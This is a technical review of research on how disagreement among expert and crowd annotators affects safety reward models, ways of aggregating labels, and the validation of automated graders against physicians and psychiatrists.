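Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. They trained three versions of the language model BERT on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. One version learned from majority votes and another from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and its prediction was the average of those outputs.

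| Training labels | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong about a hateful/offensive split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy on any type of disputed post. Separate outputs did worse overall on disputed posts, and accuracy on those labeled "offensive" fell from 45.4% to 24.5%. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed earlier, in how people label the posts.

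However, accuracy is a poor test of a soft label because it counts a model as wrong when it sides with the dissenting annotator on a disputed post. A soft label of 0.67 for "hateful" still makes "hateful" the most likely answer, so minimizing the loss should make the model less confident without changing which label it picks. That is roughly what happened. Some of the drop in accuracy is unavoidable. If two thirds of annotators would call a post hateful and one third offensive, a second panel of three would reach the same majority only about 74% of the time.

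Lower confidence could benefit a safety reward model, because its score determines how strongly training pushes the language model. But the study reports confidence only for wrong answers, so the models may have become less confident in general, including when they were right. This is a particular concern for the version with 106 outputs, because averaging many different predictions tends to pull the result toward the middle.

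*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found a similar pattern. Training on soft labels or on individual annotators' labels had more effect on which comments the models and annotators agreed about than on how closely they agreed overall. The models trained on soft labels were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method at identifying the comments that divided annotators.

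### Soft labels from only three votes

The case for soft labels is strongest when there are many votes. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that a model that outputs probabilities should learn from the distribution of annotators' answers, because it is a much better estimate than any single vote. It also argues that soft labels make the model's confidence better calibrated and reduce overfitting, in which the model memorises accidents of the training data.

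With only three experts, however, the vote share is a crude estimate, and even a unanimous panel is weak evidence of what the whole profession thinks.

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) used CIFAR-10H, a set of images with labels from many people. They trained the model on individual votes in turn, instead of on one soft label that combined them. Individual votes worked better than soft labels when there were only a few votes per image, and the advantage was larger when those few votes were further from the full distribution of votes. The two methods did equally well when the full distribution was available.

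This result is slightly surprising, because a soft label and a randomly drawn vote give the same loss on average. The two methods can still produce different models because training takes a different path with each. For a panel of three, the result favours keeping every expert's verdict and training on each one separately, although a method that works for classifying images might not work for scoring conversations.

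### What reward models do with disputed pairs

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models directly. It used two sets of paired responses, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, that included each annotator's judgments. Annotators had diverging preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Most of these disagreements involved an unclear prompt or the length or complexity of a response, but some concerned safety. In a sample from MultiPref, 20% of disagreements involved a choice between two refusals.

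The researchers trained reward models on combined labels or on every individual label. They trained one model on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5. The table shows how far apart this model scored the two responses in pairs left out of its training data.

| Annotators' judgments | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Agreed on the better response | 1.57 |
| Strongly preferred opposite responses | 1.34 |
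| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |

The reward model scored the two responses in a pair almost as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Reinforcement learning with this reward model would therefore push a language model toward one side of a dispute nearly as hard as toward an answer that everyone preferred.

Training on individual labels instead of majority votes made the reward model less confident about all pairs, not just disputed ones. On MultiPref, when annotators agreed, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes gave the preferred response a 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for one trained on individual labels. For pairs that most annotators called a tie, the chance fell from 66% to 58%.

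Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small difference in scores indicated a disputed pair. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen agreed pair. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, whichever labels they were trained on. Their accuracy in predicting annotators' choices also hardly depended on the labels, at 66.3% with majority votes and 64.8% with individual labels on MultiPref.

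These results show that soft labels work differently in practice than in theory. In theory, when experts split two to one on a pair, its two scores should differ by about 0.7. That holds for a pair in the training data if the model can fit its label exactly. For a new pair, the model has to predict from the text that experts would disagree. If it can't, it assigns similar uncertainty to pairs that experts agree on and pairs that they dispute.

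The text does contain some information about disputes, though. Zhang and colleagues designed a reward model to predict both the average opinion and the spread of opinion. It reached an AUROC of 0.615 for identifying disputes on MultiPref, with about the same accuracy as the standard models. That is better than guessing, but the model would still miss many disputes or raise many false alarms.

### Random errors and lasting differences

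Random errors mostly weaken the preferences a reward model learns, while lasting differences between experts can change what it learns to reward. Suppose that one response in a pair is better and that each expert picks the worse one by mistake with probability e. With soft labels from many experts, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is again the log-odds of the label, which is 1.39 if e is 0.2 and 0.41 if e is 0.4. The difference is positive whenever e is below 0.5, so the model still ranks the better response higher.

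In two hypothetical professions, 20% of all votes go against the more popular choice. In the first, the dissent comes from random mistakes spread evenly over all pairs. In the second, 40% of experts hold a different principle that changes their choice on half of the pairs, and everyone agrees about the rest.

| | Random mistakes | Different principles |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting difference in score | 1.39 for every pair | 0.41 for disputed pairs, no limit for the rest |
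| Majority of three picks the less popular response | 10% of all pairs | 35% of disputed pairs |
| Majority of nine picks the less popular response | 2% of all pairs | 27% of disputed pairs |

In the profession that makes random mistakes, adding experts helps because a majority vote then removes nearly all the wrong labels. In the divided profession, a very large panel would also produce the same majority label every time, but it would discard the view of 40% of its members. A reward model trained on those hard labels would learn the majority's principle with full confidence.

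A reward model can also learn a lasting difference between experts because the difference depends on a visible feature of the response. Jafari and colleagues' expert C wanted every response to remind the user that it came from an AI. Suppose A and B rate a response 4 with or without this reminder, while C rates it 4 with the reminder and 2 without it.

| Rule | Label with reminder | Label without reminder |
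|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, with 3 or more counting as safe | 1 | 1 |
| Average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Unsafe if any expert objects | 1 | 0 |

Under the majority vote, including the reminder doesn't raise a response's score. Under averaging it does, and since the reminder is only one sentence, reinforcement learning would probably add it to most responses. Under the any-objection rule, a response without the reminder fails completely. The same ratings could therefore produce chatbots that behave quite differently.

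Ali and colleagues found evidence that lasting differences between raters affect a model. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were about 18% lower than women's. The researchers trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and from men, and the models trained on women's ratings were less toxic by 0.035 (p = 0.002), about half the estimated difference between averaging and majority vote. In this study, the rule for combining ratings seems to have mattered more than the raters' gender, but two psychiatrists with different principles could differ much more than these two groups did.

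### Simulated mistakes

An older experiment tested how mistakes alone affect training. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and introduced errors into the preferences derived from them. They then trained a smaller model with DPO on these preferences to write summaries or continue dialogues. They measured its win rate, or how often its output scored higher than the untrained model's.

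When fewer than 30% of preferences were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time when 45% of preferences were wrong.

Statistics can partly explain why the damage accelerates. If a vote for the better response counts as 1 and a vote for the worse one as −1, the average vote is 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate, and the variance is 1 − (1 − 2e)². The number of votes needed to identify the better response with a given certainty is roughly proportional to the variance divided by the square of the average. Raising the error rate from 20% to 40% therefore multiplies the number of votes needed by about 13.

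Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error, including preferences reversed at random and preferences more likely to be wrong when the two responses were close in quality. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm, and the researchers concluded that the rate matters more than the type. The simulations don't support extending this conclusion to disagreements over principle, because none included a group whose preferences consistently differed from the rest. The same model also supplied the "true" preferences and scored the results, but a disagreement over principle may have no such source of correct answers.

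### Removing disputed responses

Some developers handle disagreement by leaving out disputed items. Zhang and colleagues report that the original release of HelpSteer2 excludes samples with high disagreement. They restored those samples to study them.

Filtering out disagreements makes a dataset look better, whether or not it improves the model. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed items on which two students' ratings differed by three or more points, weighted kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.70. When the students compared pairs, the same filter raised it from 0.43 to 0.72. Filtering removed only about a tenth of the data, and Dsouza and Kovatchev describe the remainder as high quality. But removing the largest disagreements is bound to raise an agreement coefficient, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

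The filter also removed different items depending on the question format. The same students judged the same material in both formats, but the two sets of disputed items had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. A team that filters by agreement may therefore remove responses that are disputed only because of the format it chose, and keep others that would have been just as disputed in another format.

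In simulations, Gao and colleagues kept only pairs in which one response was clearly better. If label errors were concentrated among close pairs, this filtering improved the trained model even when it removed more than half of the data. If errors were completely random, filtering didn't help, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate. Very strict filters made the model worse in every case because they left too little data.

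Real safety teams can't filter this well, because they would have to rely on their experts' agreement to identify close pairs, whereas the researchers used the same scores that defined the truth. A filter based on agreement would also remove much of the data on topics that divide experts, such as suicide.

### Experts in intensive care

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used a panel of experts, although it trained simple medical classifiers instead of a reward model. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital rated how ill patients were in 60 cases, from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), based on six measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. The consultants' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383. The researchers then trained a separate classifier on each consultant's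 ratings. The classifiers disagreed even more on new patients, with an average kappa of 0.255 between pairs.

They then trained classifiers on two majority votes, one from all 11 consultants and one from only those they call "learnable", meaning that a classifier could reproduce the consultant's own ratings well. Apparently only three consultants qualified. They tested whether the classifiers gave an A to patients who left intensive care alive within the hour and an E to patients who died within it. Training on the full vote scored 0.254 and training on the learnable consultants' vote scored 0.438, where the score is roughly the share of patients classified correctly.

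This looks like a strong argument for choosing experts before combining their ratings, and it was tested against real outcomes, which is rare. But the scoring favours consultants who use the ends of the scale, A and E. A classifier that gave a B to a patient about to leave intensive care alive was marked wrong, although the consultants had rated severity, not predicted discharge. Combining 11 opinions could easily produce fewer As and Es.

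A second test in the same study supports this explanation. The researchers averaged predictions over five hours and counted anything up to the middle of the scale as a prediction of discharge. The learnable consultants' vote was then only slightly better than the full majority vote. Across the individual consultants, the correlation between learnability and performance was −0.51, compared with 0.51 in the original test, so the more learnable consultants now tended to do worse. With 11 consultants and 60 training cases, neither correlation is precise, but the change of sign suggests that the benefit depended on the scoring.

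Learnability is also a risky way to choose experts for a safety panel. An expert who follows a simple rule or habit can be easy to imitate without being right. Jafari and colleagues' expert C, who gave nearly every response the same score for boundaries, would be highly learnable, while an expert who weighed each user's circumstances would look much less so.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained safety reward models on one expert panel's ratings using different rules for converting the ratings into labels, though such a comparison may have been published elsewhere. Jafari and colleagues released each psychiatrist's scores for 360 responses, which would allow a small first attempt. A convincing comparison would need a larger set of responses, with the same responses and number of labels under every rule, and several training runs per rule to separate the effect of the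 labels from random variation between runs.

The choice of test would matter as much as the choice of label. A test based on majority labels would favour the model trained on them, so the researchers should compare each model's scores with individual ratings from experts who weren't on the training panel, and report results separately for responses the experts agreed on and those they disputed. They should also train a language model with each reward model and have experts read its responses, because even a small bonus for, say, reminding users that they're talking to an AI could lead the language model to do it in every conversation.

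## Can a reward model represent several expert views at once?

A reward model can output a separate score for each expert or group, or a distribution of scores. Reinforcement learning still needs one number per response, so the developer must eventually combine the views, but can change the rule for doing so without retraining the reward model. The main obstacle is that these designs learn from many raters or from many ratings by each rater, and expert panels usually supply neither.

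| Design | Input | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output per annotator | Text | Each annotator's predicted label | Cross-entropy, summed over those who rated the text |
| Jury learning | Text, annotator and the annotator's groups | That annotator's predicted rating | Squared error |
| Distributional reward model | Prompt and response | A distribution of scores | Negative log probability of the observed preference |
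| Mixture of reward models | Prompt and response | One score per group | Negative log of the groups' combined probability of the observed preference |

### One output per annotator

The first two designs come from research on hate speech and toxic comments. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave a text classifier one output for each annotator. A shared language model converts a post into a list of numbers, and a small separate layer for each annotator turns those numbers into a predicted label. The loss for one post is

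L = −Σⱼ [yⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ)]

where yⱼ is annotator j's label, pⱼ is the predicted probability that j labels the post hateful, and the sum covers only the people who rated it. The shared part learns from every label, while each annotator's layer learns only from that person's labels.

The researchers tested this on 27,665 social media posts, each with about three labels from a pool of 18 annotators. A majority vote of the 18 predictions matched the human majority slightly better than a model trained directly on majority labels, with F1 scores of 59.5 and 57.3 out of 100. The spread of the predictions also tracked disagreement among the annotators better than that model's confidence did. Training took only about 9% longer.

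But each of those annotators labelled about 4,800 posts on average. In a second dataset, on emotions, 29 of the 82 annotators each supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels. Separate outputs beat majority labels on only two of the six emotions. After the researchers removed those 29 people, separate outputs did better on four, though the ranges of results still overlapped. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists each rated only 360 responses.

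The separate outputs also have to be combined. Muhumuza and colleagues point out that averaging them can erase minority views that individual outputs have learned. Their own separate outputs did worse than majority labels on disputed posts.

Giving each annotator a separate output takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of them. Davani and colleagues suggested using one output per cluster of like-minded annotators, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) develops a method for clustering annotators by agreement. Oesterling and colleagues instead use a separate small model, called an Annotator Policy Model, for each person.

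### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user decide whose views count. Its model predicts how each annotator would rate a comment, using the text, the annotator's identity and characteristics such as gender or political affiliation. The user then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median of those averages. The median limits the effect of large prediction errors for a few people, but not of errors for most of them.

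The training data contained 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from 17,280 annotators. On a five-point scale, predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same score for everyone. When 18 online community moderators chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

A jury's makeup can also depend on the topic. In one of the researchers' scenarios, a site reserves four of twelve seats for members of the group a news article is about. A clinical team could give more seats to crisis specialists when a user mentions suicide. With only three experts, however, each kind of seat has at most one person to fill it, and every jury of three is the original panel.

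### Scores as distributions

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied a related idea to reward models. They first proved that ordinary Bradley-Terry training already follows a voting rule. Given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, it ranks responses by Borda count, a response's average chance of beating the others. A developer who pools everyone's preferences has therefore chosen a rule for combining views, perhaps without knowing it.

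Borda count gives little weight to how much is at stake for each person. In the researchers' example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on their preferences teaches the chatbot to leave out the grant, although the students who need it lose far more than the others gain.

Their alternative outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. If raters preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

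L = −log Φ[(μ⁺ − μ⁻) / √(σ⁺² + σ⁻²)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A second version outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. It can represent two opposing camps, which a single bell curve can't.

The researchers trained both versions on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without marking which was which. They then tested how often each model scored a harmful "jailbroken" reply above a safe one. In the table, "lowest 1%" means they used the score at the bottom 1% of the distribution.

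| Model | Prefers the jailbroken reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate probabilities | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Separate probabilities, lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions of the model that learned a distribution did worse than the standard model until the researchers switched to a cautious score, so learning a distribution didn't make the models safer by itself. The conflict in these data was between two criteria, and a split between experts applying the same criterion may be harder to learn.

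Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) later proved a further limit of pairwise data in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Comparisons alone can't determine the overall scale of the means and spreads, or the level of the means. For example, if 60% of raters prefer one response, the difference in means could be 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or 2.5 with a combined spread of 10.

Their solution adds two yes/no labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding them, then

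σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

μ = τ₁ + σΦ⁻¹(q₁)

For example, if a response has an 84% chance of exceeding 2 and a 50% chance of exceeding 4, its mean is 4 and its spread is about 2. Training adds the loss for these labels to the loss for preferences. Fang and colleagues report that this method improved both the reward models and the language models trained with them on four datasets with divided preferences.

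In their experiments, they applied the thresholds to scores from other reward models or language-model judges, so the extra labels didn't directly record human disagreement. A clinical team could record it directly by applying thresholds to the expert ratings it already has. On a five-point scale, each rating shows whether the expert scored the response 2 or above, and whether they scored it 4 or above.

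Other recent models do not assume that the reward follows a bell curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the reward as a general probability distribution over scores and shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its predicted distributions have several peaks more often when human raters disagree more. A team would want this pattern for a response that divides two schools of thought.

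### One reward function per group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate Bradley-Terry reward function for each group of annotators and uses expectation-maximisation to find the groups. In one experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. A language model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews and ignored conciseness. The paper's theory predicts that a single reward will serve a group worse when the group's preferences are more distinctive and its share of the data is smaller.

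Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the importance of each group depend on the prompt. For one comparison, the main part of the loss is

L = −log Σₖ wₖ(x) σ(rₖ(x, y⁺) − rₖ(x, y⁻))

Here rₖ is group k's reward function, wₖ(x) is its weight for prompt x, and σ is again the logistic function. A further term penalizes putting all the weight on one group. The method doesn't require data on who made each choice. But the researchers built two of the training sets by mixing comparisons on different qualities of a response, so the "groups" it finds may correspond to criteria instead of people with different principles.

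*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) builds the groups' reward functions on common features, because groups may share some preferences. This would suit clinicians, who can disagree about AI disclaimers but agree that nobody should stop a prescribed medicine suddenly.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a set of reward functions, without using raters' groups or identities, so that the share of functions that prefer a response matches the share of raters who preferred it. Each reward function then produces its own language model, so someone must choose which model answers a given user. The paper acknowledges that a single standard may be appropriate for safety. That is plausible for weapon-making instructions, but the psychiatrists' ratings make it doubtful for mental health.

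### Getting back to one number

The reinforcement learning step maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL

where β × KL is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The formula takes a single r for each response, so a developer who trains one language model has to reduce several scores to one.

Suppose a harm-first framework scores a reply only on whether it could hurt the user, while an engagement-first framework also scores it on whether the user will keep seeking help. Response 1 is cautious but cold, and scores 0.9 under the harm-first framework and 0.3 under the engagement-first one. Response 2 is warmer but riskier, and scores 0.6 and 0.5 respectively.

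| Rule | Response 1 | Response 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.55 | Response 1 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.50 | Response 2 |
| 10% quantile, if 20% of experts are engagement-first | 0.30 | 0.50 | Response 2 |
| 10% quantile, if 5% of experts are engagement-first | 0.90 | 0.60 | Response 1 |
| Harm-first framework only | 0.90 | 0.60 | Response 1 |
| Engagement-first framework only | 0.30 | 0.50 | Response 2 |

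The mean lets a large gain under one framework outweigh a loss under the other. It ranks response 1 higher whenever the harm-first framework has more than 40% of the weight. Averaging also requires a point to have the same value under both frameworks. Bradley-Terry scores don't guarantee this, because a group that chooses more consistently gets larger score differences and therefore more influence on the mean.

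The minimum protects the framework that scores a response lower, but it depends on how strictly each group rates. If the engagement-first experts rated everything 0.4 higher, the minimums would be 0.7 and 0.6, and response 1 would win. Response 1 would still have the higher mean, by the same margin as before. This is a serious problem for reward functions trained on pairs, because pairs don't determine the overall level of each group's scores. A team therefore needs absolute ratings on a common scale before it can use the minimum. Even then, an expert who knows the rule can veto a response by giving it the lowest score.

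Chakraborty and colleagues take the minimum of the groups' average rewards across all prompts, so a group can lose on one response and gain on another. *MPO* (2025) describes this training as giving priority to the worst-performing reward. If one group's scores are lower everywhere, training follows that group's scores. With the psychiatrists' raw scores for boundaries, the rule would mostly follow expert C, who gave far lower scores than the others.

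A low quantile ignores views held by a smaller share of experts than the cut-off, so it works only if the team knows roughly how common each view is. *DARC* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean and applies the resulting score while the language model is generating its answer. If the penalty is the standard deviation multiplied by λ, response 1 scores 0.60 − 0.30λ and response 2 scores 0.55 − 0.05λ, so response 2 wins once λ exceeds 0.2. Because this method treats disagreement as a danger, it can favour a bland reply that every expert finds mediocre over one that most find excellent.

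Choosing the framework by context avoids a permanent compromise between frameworks. Shen and colleagues update the weights from a small number of preferences collected in a known context, multiplying each framework's weight by exp(−loss/τ), where τ controls how fast the weights change. Suppose two frameworks start with equal weight, and one gives the observed choice a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. With τ = 1, their normalized weights become 0.8 and 0.2. A crisis line could use this method to adapt a general reward model to its own clinicians. If the context is unclear and the frameworks are weighted equally, the combined score is again the mean.

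### What three experts can't reveal

Suppose 20% of a profession holds a particular framework. A random panel of three has a 51% chance of including nobody who holds it, and no model can learn a view missing from its data. A panel needs 14 experts to have a 95% chance of including at least one who holds the framework. If one expert in a panel of three does hold it, the 95% confidence interval for its share of the profession runs from about 1% to 91%. Having the same three people rate thousands more responses would not narrow that interval.

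A reward model output trained on one expert's labels learns that person's habits as well as their framework. Separating the two requires several experts who share the framework. If 20% of the profession holds a framework, a random panel would need 15 members to include three of those people on average. Recruiting by framework would require fewer people, but the panel could not then be used to estimate how common each framework is.

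A small panel can provide enough data for a simpler model, such as the one Lamparth and colleagues fitted to their eight experts' ratings. That model has only a few parameters for each expert, which reduces the risk of overfitting to individual questions, but those parameters can't represent a second set of principles.

Research with members of the public shows how much more data these designs can use. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) created the DIVE dataset in *Whose View of Safety?*. For this dataset, 637 people rated the harmfulness of 1,000 prompts, each paired with an image a model generated from it. The raters came from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity.

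| Data | Raters | Ratings per item | Items per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davani and colleagues, hate speech | 18 | 3 | About 4,800 |
| Gordon and colleagues | 17,280 | 5 | About 31 |
| DIVE | 637 | About 32 | About 50 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 360 |

DIVE's ratings per item are calculated from the 31,980 ratings reported in the paper's statistics section. The introduction gives 35,164, perhaps because that total includes ratings from people who failed attention checks. Jafari and colleagues would have needed about 32 psychiatrists to rate each response to match DIVE's coverage.

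Even DIVE has only about one rating per group for each image, so researchers can't measure disagreement within a group about a single image and have to look for patterns across many images. Overall agreement was low (0.24 on a chance-corrected scale), partly because Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which trained raters had already disagreed.

Group membership also predicted people's views imperfectly. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a ratio of 1 means that members agree with one another no more than with outsiders. The ratio reached about 1.4 for Black raters aged 18 to 27, but most groups' ratios were close to 1. Job titles or declared frameworks might predict clinicians' ratings better, but a team would have to test that before building a reward function for each title or framework.

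Simulated raters were a poor substitute for real ones. When the researchers asked a small language model to rate images as a member of each group would, its ratings had an average rank correlation of only about 0.23 with the group's real ratings. A larger model might do better, but a team would still need real experts from each framework to check its ratings.

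## How should an automated grader be tested when experts disagree?

Developers should compare an automated grader with individual experts, and judge the result by how often those experts agree with one another. A grader that agrees with a psychiatrist 75% of the time is doing badly if two psychiatrists agree with each other 95% of the time, but well if they agree 70% of the time. Developers should also check disputed responses separately, because a grader can score well on average and still take the same side in every dispute.

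### The agreement ceiling

Researchers often treat the agreement rate between experts as the upper limit for a grader's agreement with an expert. If two physicians give the same verdict on 77.5% of items, as in HealthBench, a grader that judges as another physician would will match any one of them about 77.5% of the time. To match a particular physician 95% of the time, it would have to reproduce that person's habits and mistakes.

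The rate at which experts agree with each other is a fair benchmark for a grader, but a grader can exceed it. Suppose a share p of experts would pass an item. Two randomly chosen experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A grader that always gives the majority verdict matches a random expert with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If 70% of experts would pass the item, two experts agree 58% of the time, but this grader matches an expert 70% of the time.

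The real ceiling is therefore the average share of experts in the majority. If two experts agree on 77.5% of items on average, the ceiling lies between 77.5% and 87%. It is 77.5% if every item is either unanimous or evenly split, and 87% if all items are equally divisive.

A grader can score even higher against a consensus, because a consensus removes some individual mistakes. Individual experts also score higher against it, partly because they helped to make it. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 74.4% of the 977 items that both had labelled. When they disagreed, the adjudicated label had to match one of them, so on average it must have matched each physician about 87% of the time. Comparing a grader with that 87% would be unfair, because the grader's verdicts weren't used to set the adjudicated labels.

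### Leaving one expert out

A leave-one-out comparison removes this advantage. The team sets one expert aside, scores both the grader and that expert against the remaining experts, and repeats this for every expert.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a version of this with three senior physicians. Each physician is scored against the verdict the other two share, and when those two disagree, a fourth physician decides the reference verdict. The grader passes if its score is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their mean. The second condition is too easy to meet with a small sample, because testing fewer items widens the interval and can let a mediocre grader pass.

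*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a formal test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Exclude expert j. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining experts who match the grader and the share who match expert j. For numerical ratings, use the typical distance from the remaining experts' ratings instead.
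2. Calculate G, the share of items on which the grader does at least as well as expert j, and E, the share on which expert j does at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether G is significantly greater than E − ε. The margin ε allows the grader to be slightly worse, because it is cheaper than an expert.
4. Repeat for every expert, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
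5. Calculate the share of experts the grader beats. It passes if this share is at least 0.5.

Suppose a grader and expert A judge 100 items as pass or fail. The grader does better on 9, A does better on 7, and they tie on 84. The grader then does at least as well as A on 93% of items (G = 0.93), and A does at least as well as the grader on 91% (E = 0.91). With a margin of ε = 0.1, the t-statistic is about −3.0 and the p-value about 0.002, so the grader beats A. With ε = 0, the p-value is about 0.31, so the grader doesn't beat A. A safety team may want to set the margin close to zero.

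When a panel of three experts gives pass/fail verdicts, the test rewards a grader for siding with the majority on split items but never penalises it for siding with the dissenter. A grader that sides with the majority beats the dissenter and ties with the other two experts, while one that sides with the dissenter ties with all three. A grader can lose only by contradicting a unanimous panel.

In experiments on ten datasets, Calderon and colleagues found at least one model and prompt that passed on nine of them. They suggest a stricter pass mark than 0.5 where the stakes are high, and offer a variant of the test that gives more weight to minority opinions.

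### When different experts rate different items

The alternative annotator test needs the same experts throughout, which many projects can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a replacement that ignores who gave each rating. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws at least three human ratings for each, and replaces one of them at random with the grader's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and the mixed panel. By default, the grader passes if disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples. For example, if the human panel's alpha is 0.36, the mixed panel's must be above about 0.30.

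Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs, or 95 with each model's best prompt. In many of the passing cases, adding the model raised the panel's agreement, which could not happen with a true ceiling.

Two requirements limit this test's use with safety panels. It needs three ratings per item, and HealthBench has a median of two. Omar and colleagues also recommend it only if human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the experts have too little agreement for a grader to preserve. Agreement among Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists was well below 0.2 on harm and boundaries, so no grader could meaningfully pass the test on those criteria.

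### HealthBench's grader

HealthBench's developers checked GPT-4.1 as a grader against physicians in 2025. They used macro F1, which gives equal weight to criteria that a response met and criteria that it didn't. For each class,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts correct uses of that class, FP counts wrong uses and FN counts the cases missed. Macro F1 is the average of the two values. If 77% of criteria are met, a grader that always answers "met" has a raw agreement of 77% but a macro F1 of only 0.435.

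Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709. For comparison, the two experts in the earlier 400-item example agree on 77.5% of items and have a macro F1 of 0.68 against each other. HealthBench also reports agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the model and physicians. Those figures probably use a measure other than raw agreement, or a finer breakdown than the benchmark's seven groups, since physicians agreed on 70% to 81% of cases in each group.

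GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other, but this doesn't show that it grades as well as one more physician, because it may make different mistakes. When many physicians share the work, their errors partly cancel out, whereas a single grader repeats its errors across all the responses it judges.

Results for newer graders are mixed. On 52 cases that overlap with HealthBench's published physician verdicts, the graders in *JHealthBench-L* had a macro F1 of 0.667 to 0.674, below the 0.728 between physicians. The sample is small, but it is evidence against assuming that graders now outperform physicians. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had three strong models from different families grade the same HealthBench answers and found that their verdicts varied. It notes that GPT-4.1 is still the recommended grader for HealthBench, while the newer HealthBench Professional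 recommends GPT-5.4. Validating either of these graders doesn't validate the other.

The benchmark also depends on which physicians supply it. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions, but the first group is mostly residents and the second is mostly fully qualified attending physicians. Some of their disagreement may come from this difference in seniority, which would make the human benchmark easier for a grader to reach.

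### Three graders for mental health

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested automated graders on replies to users with psychosis. Clinicians helped write seven yes/no criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion. Two people without clinical training then applied the criteria to 64 replies. They agreed with a kappa of 0.80 and resolved their disagreements by reviewing them together.

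Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa with this consensus was 0.75, Qwen's was 0.68 and Kimi's was 0.56. A majority vote of the three, which the researchers call a jury, reached 0.74. The 0.01 gap between Gemini and the jury is too small to show that either is better, especially as the 64 replies answer only 16 user messages.

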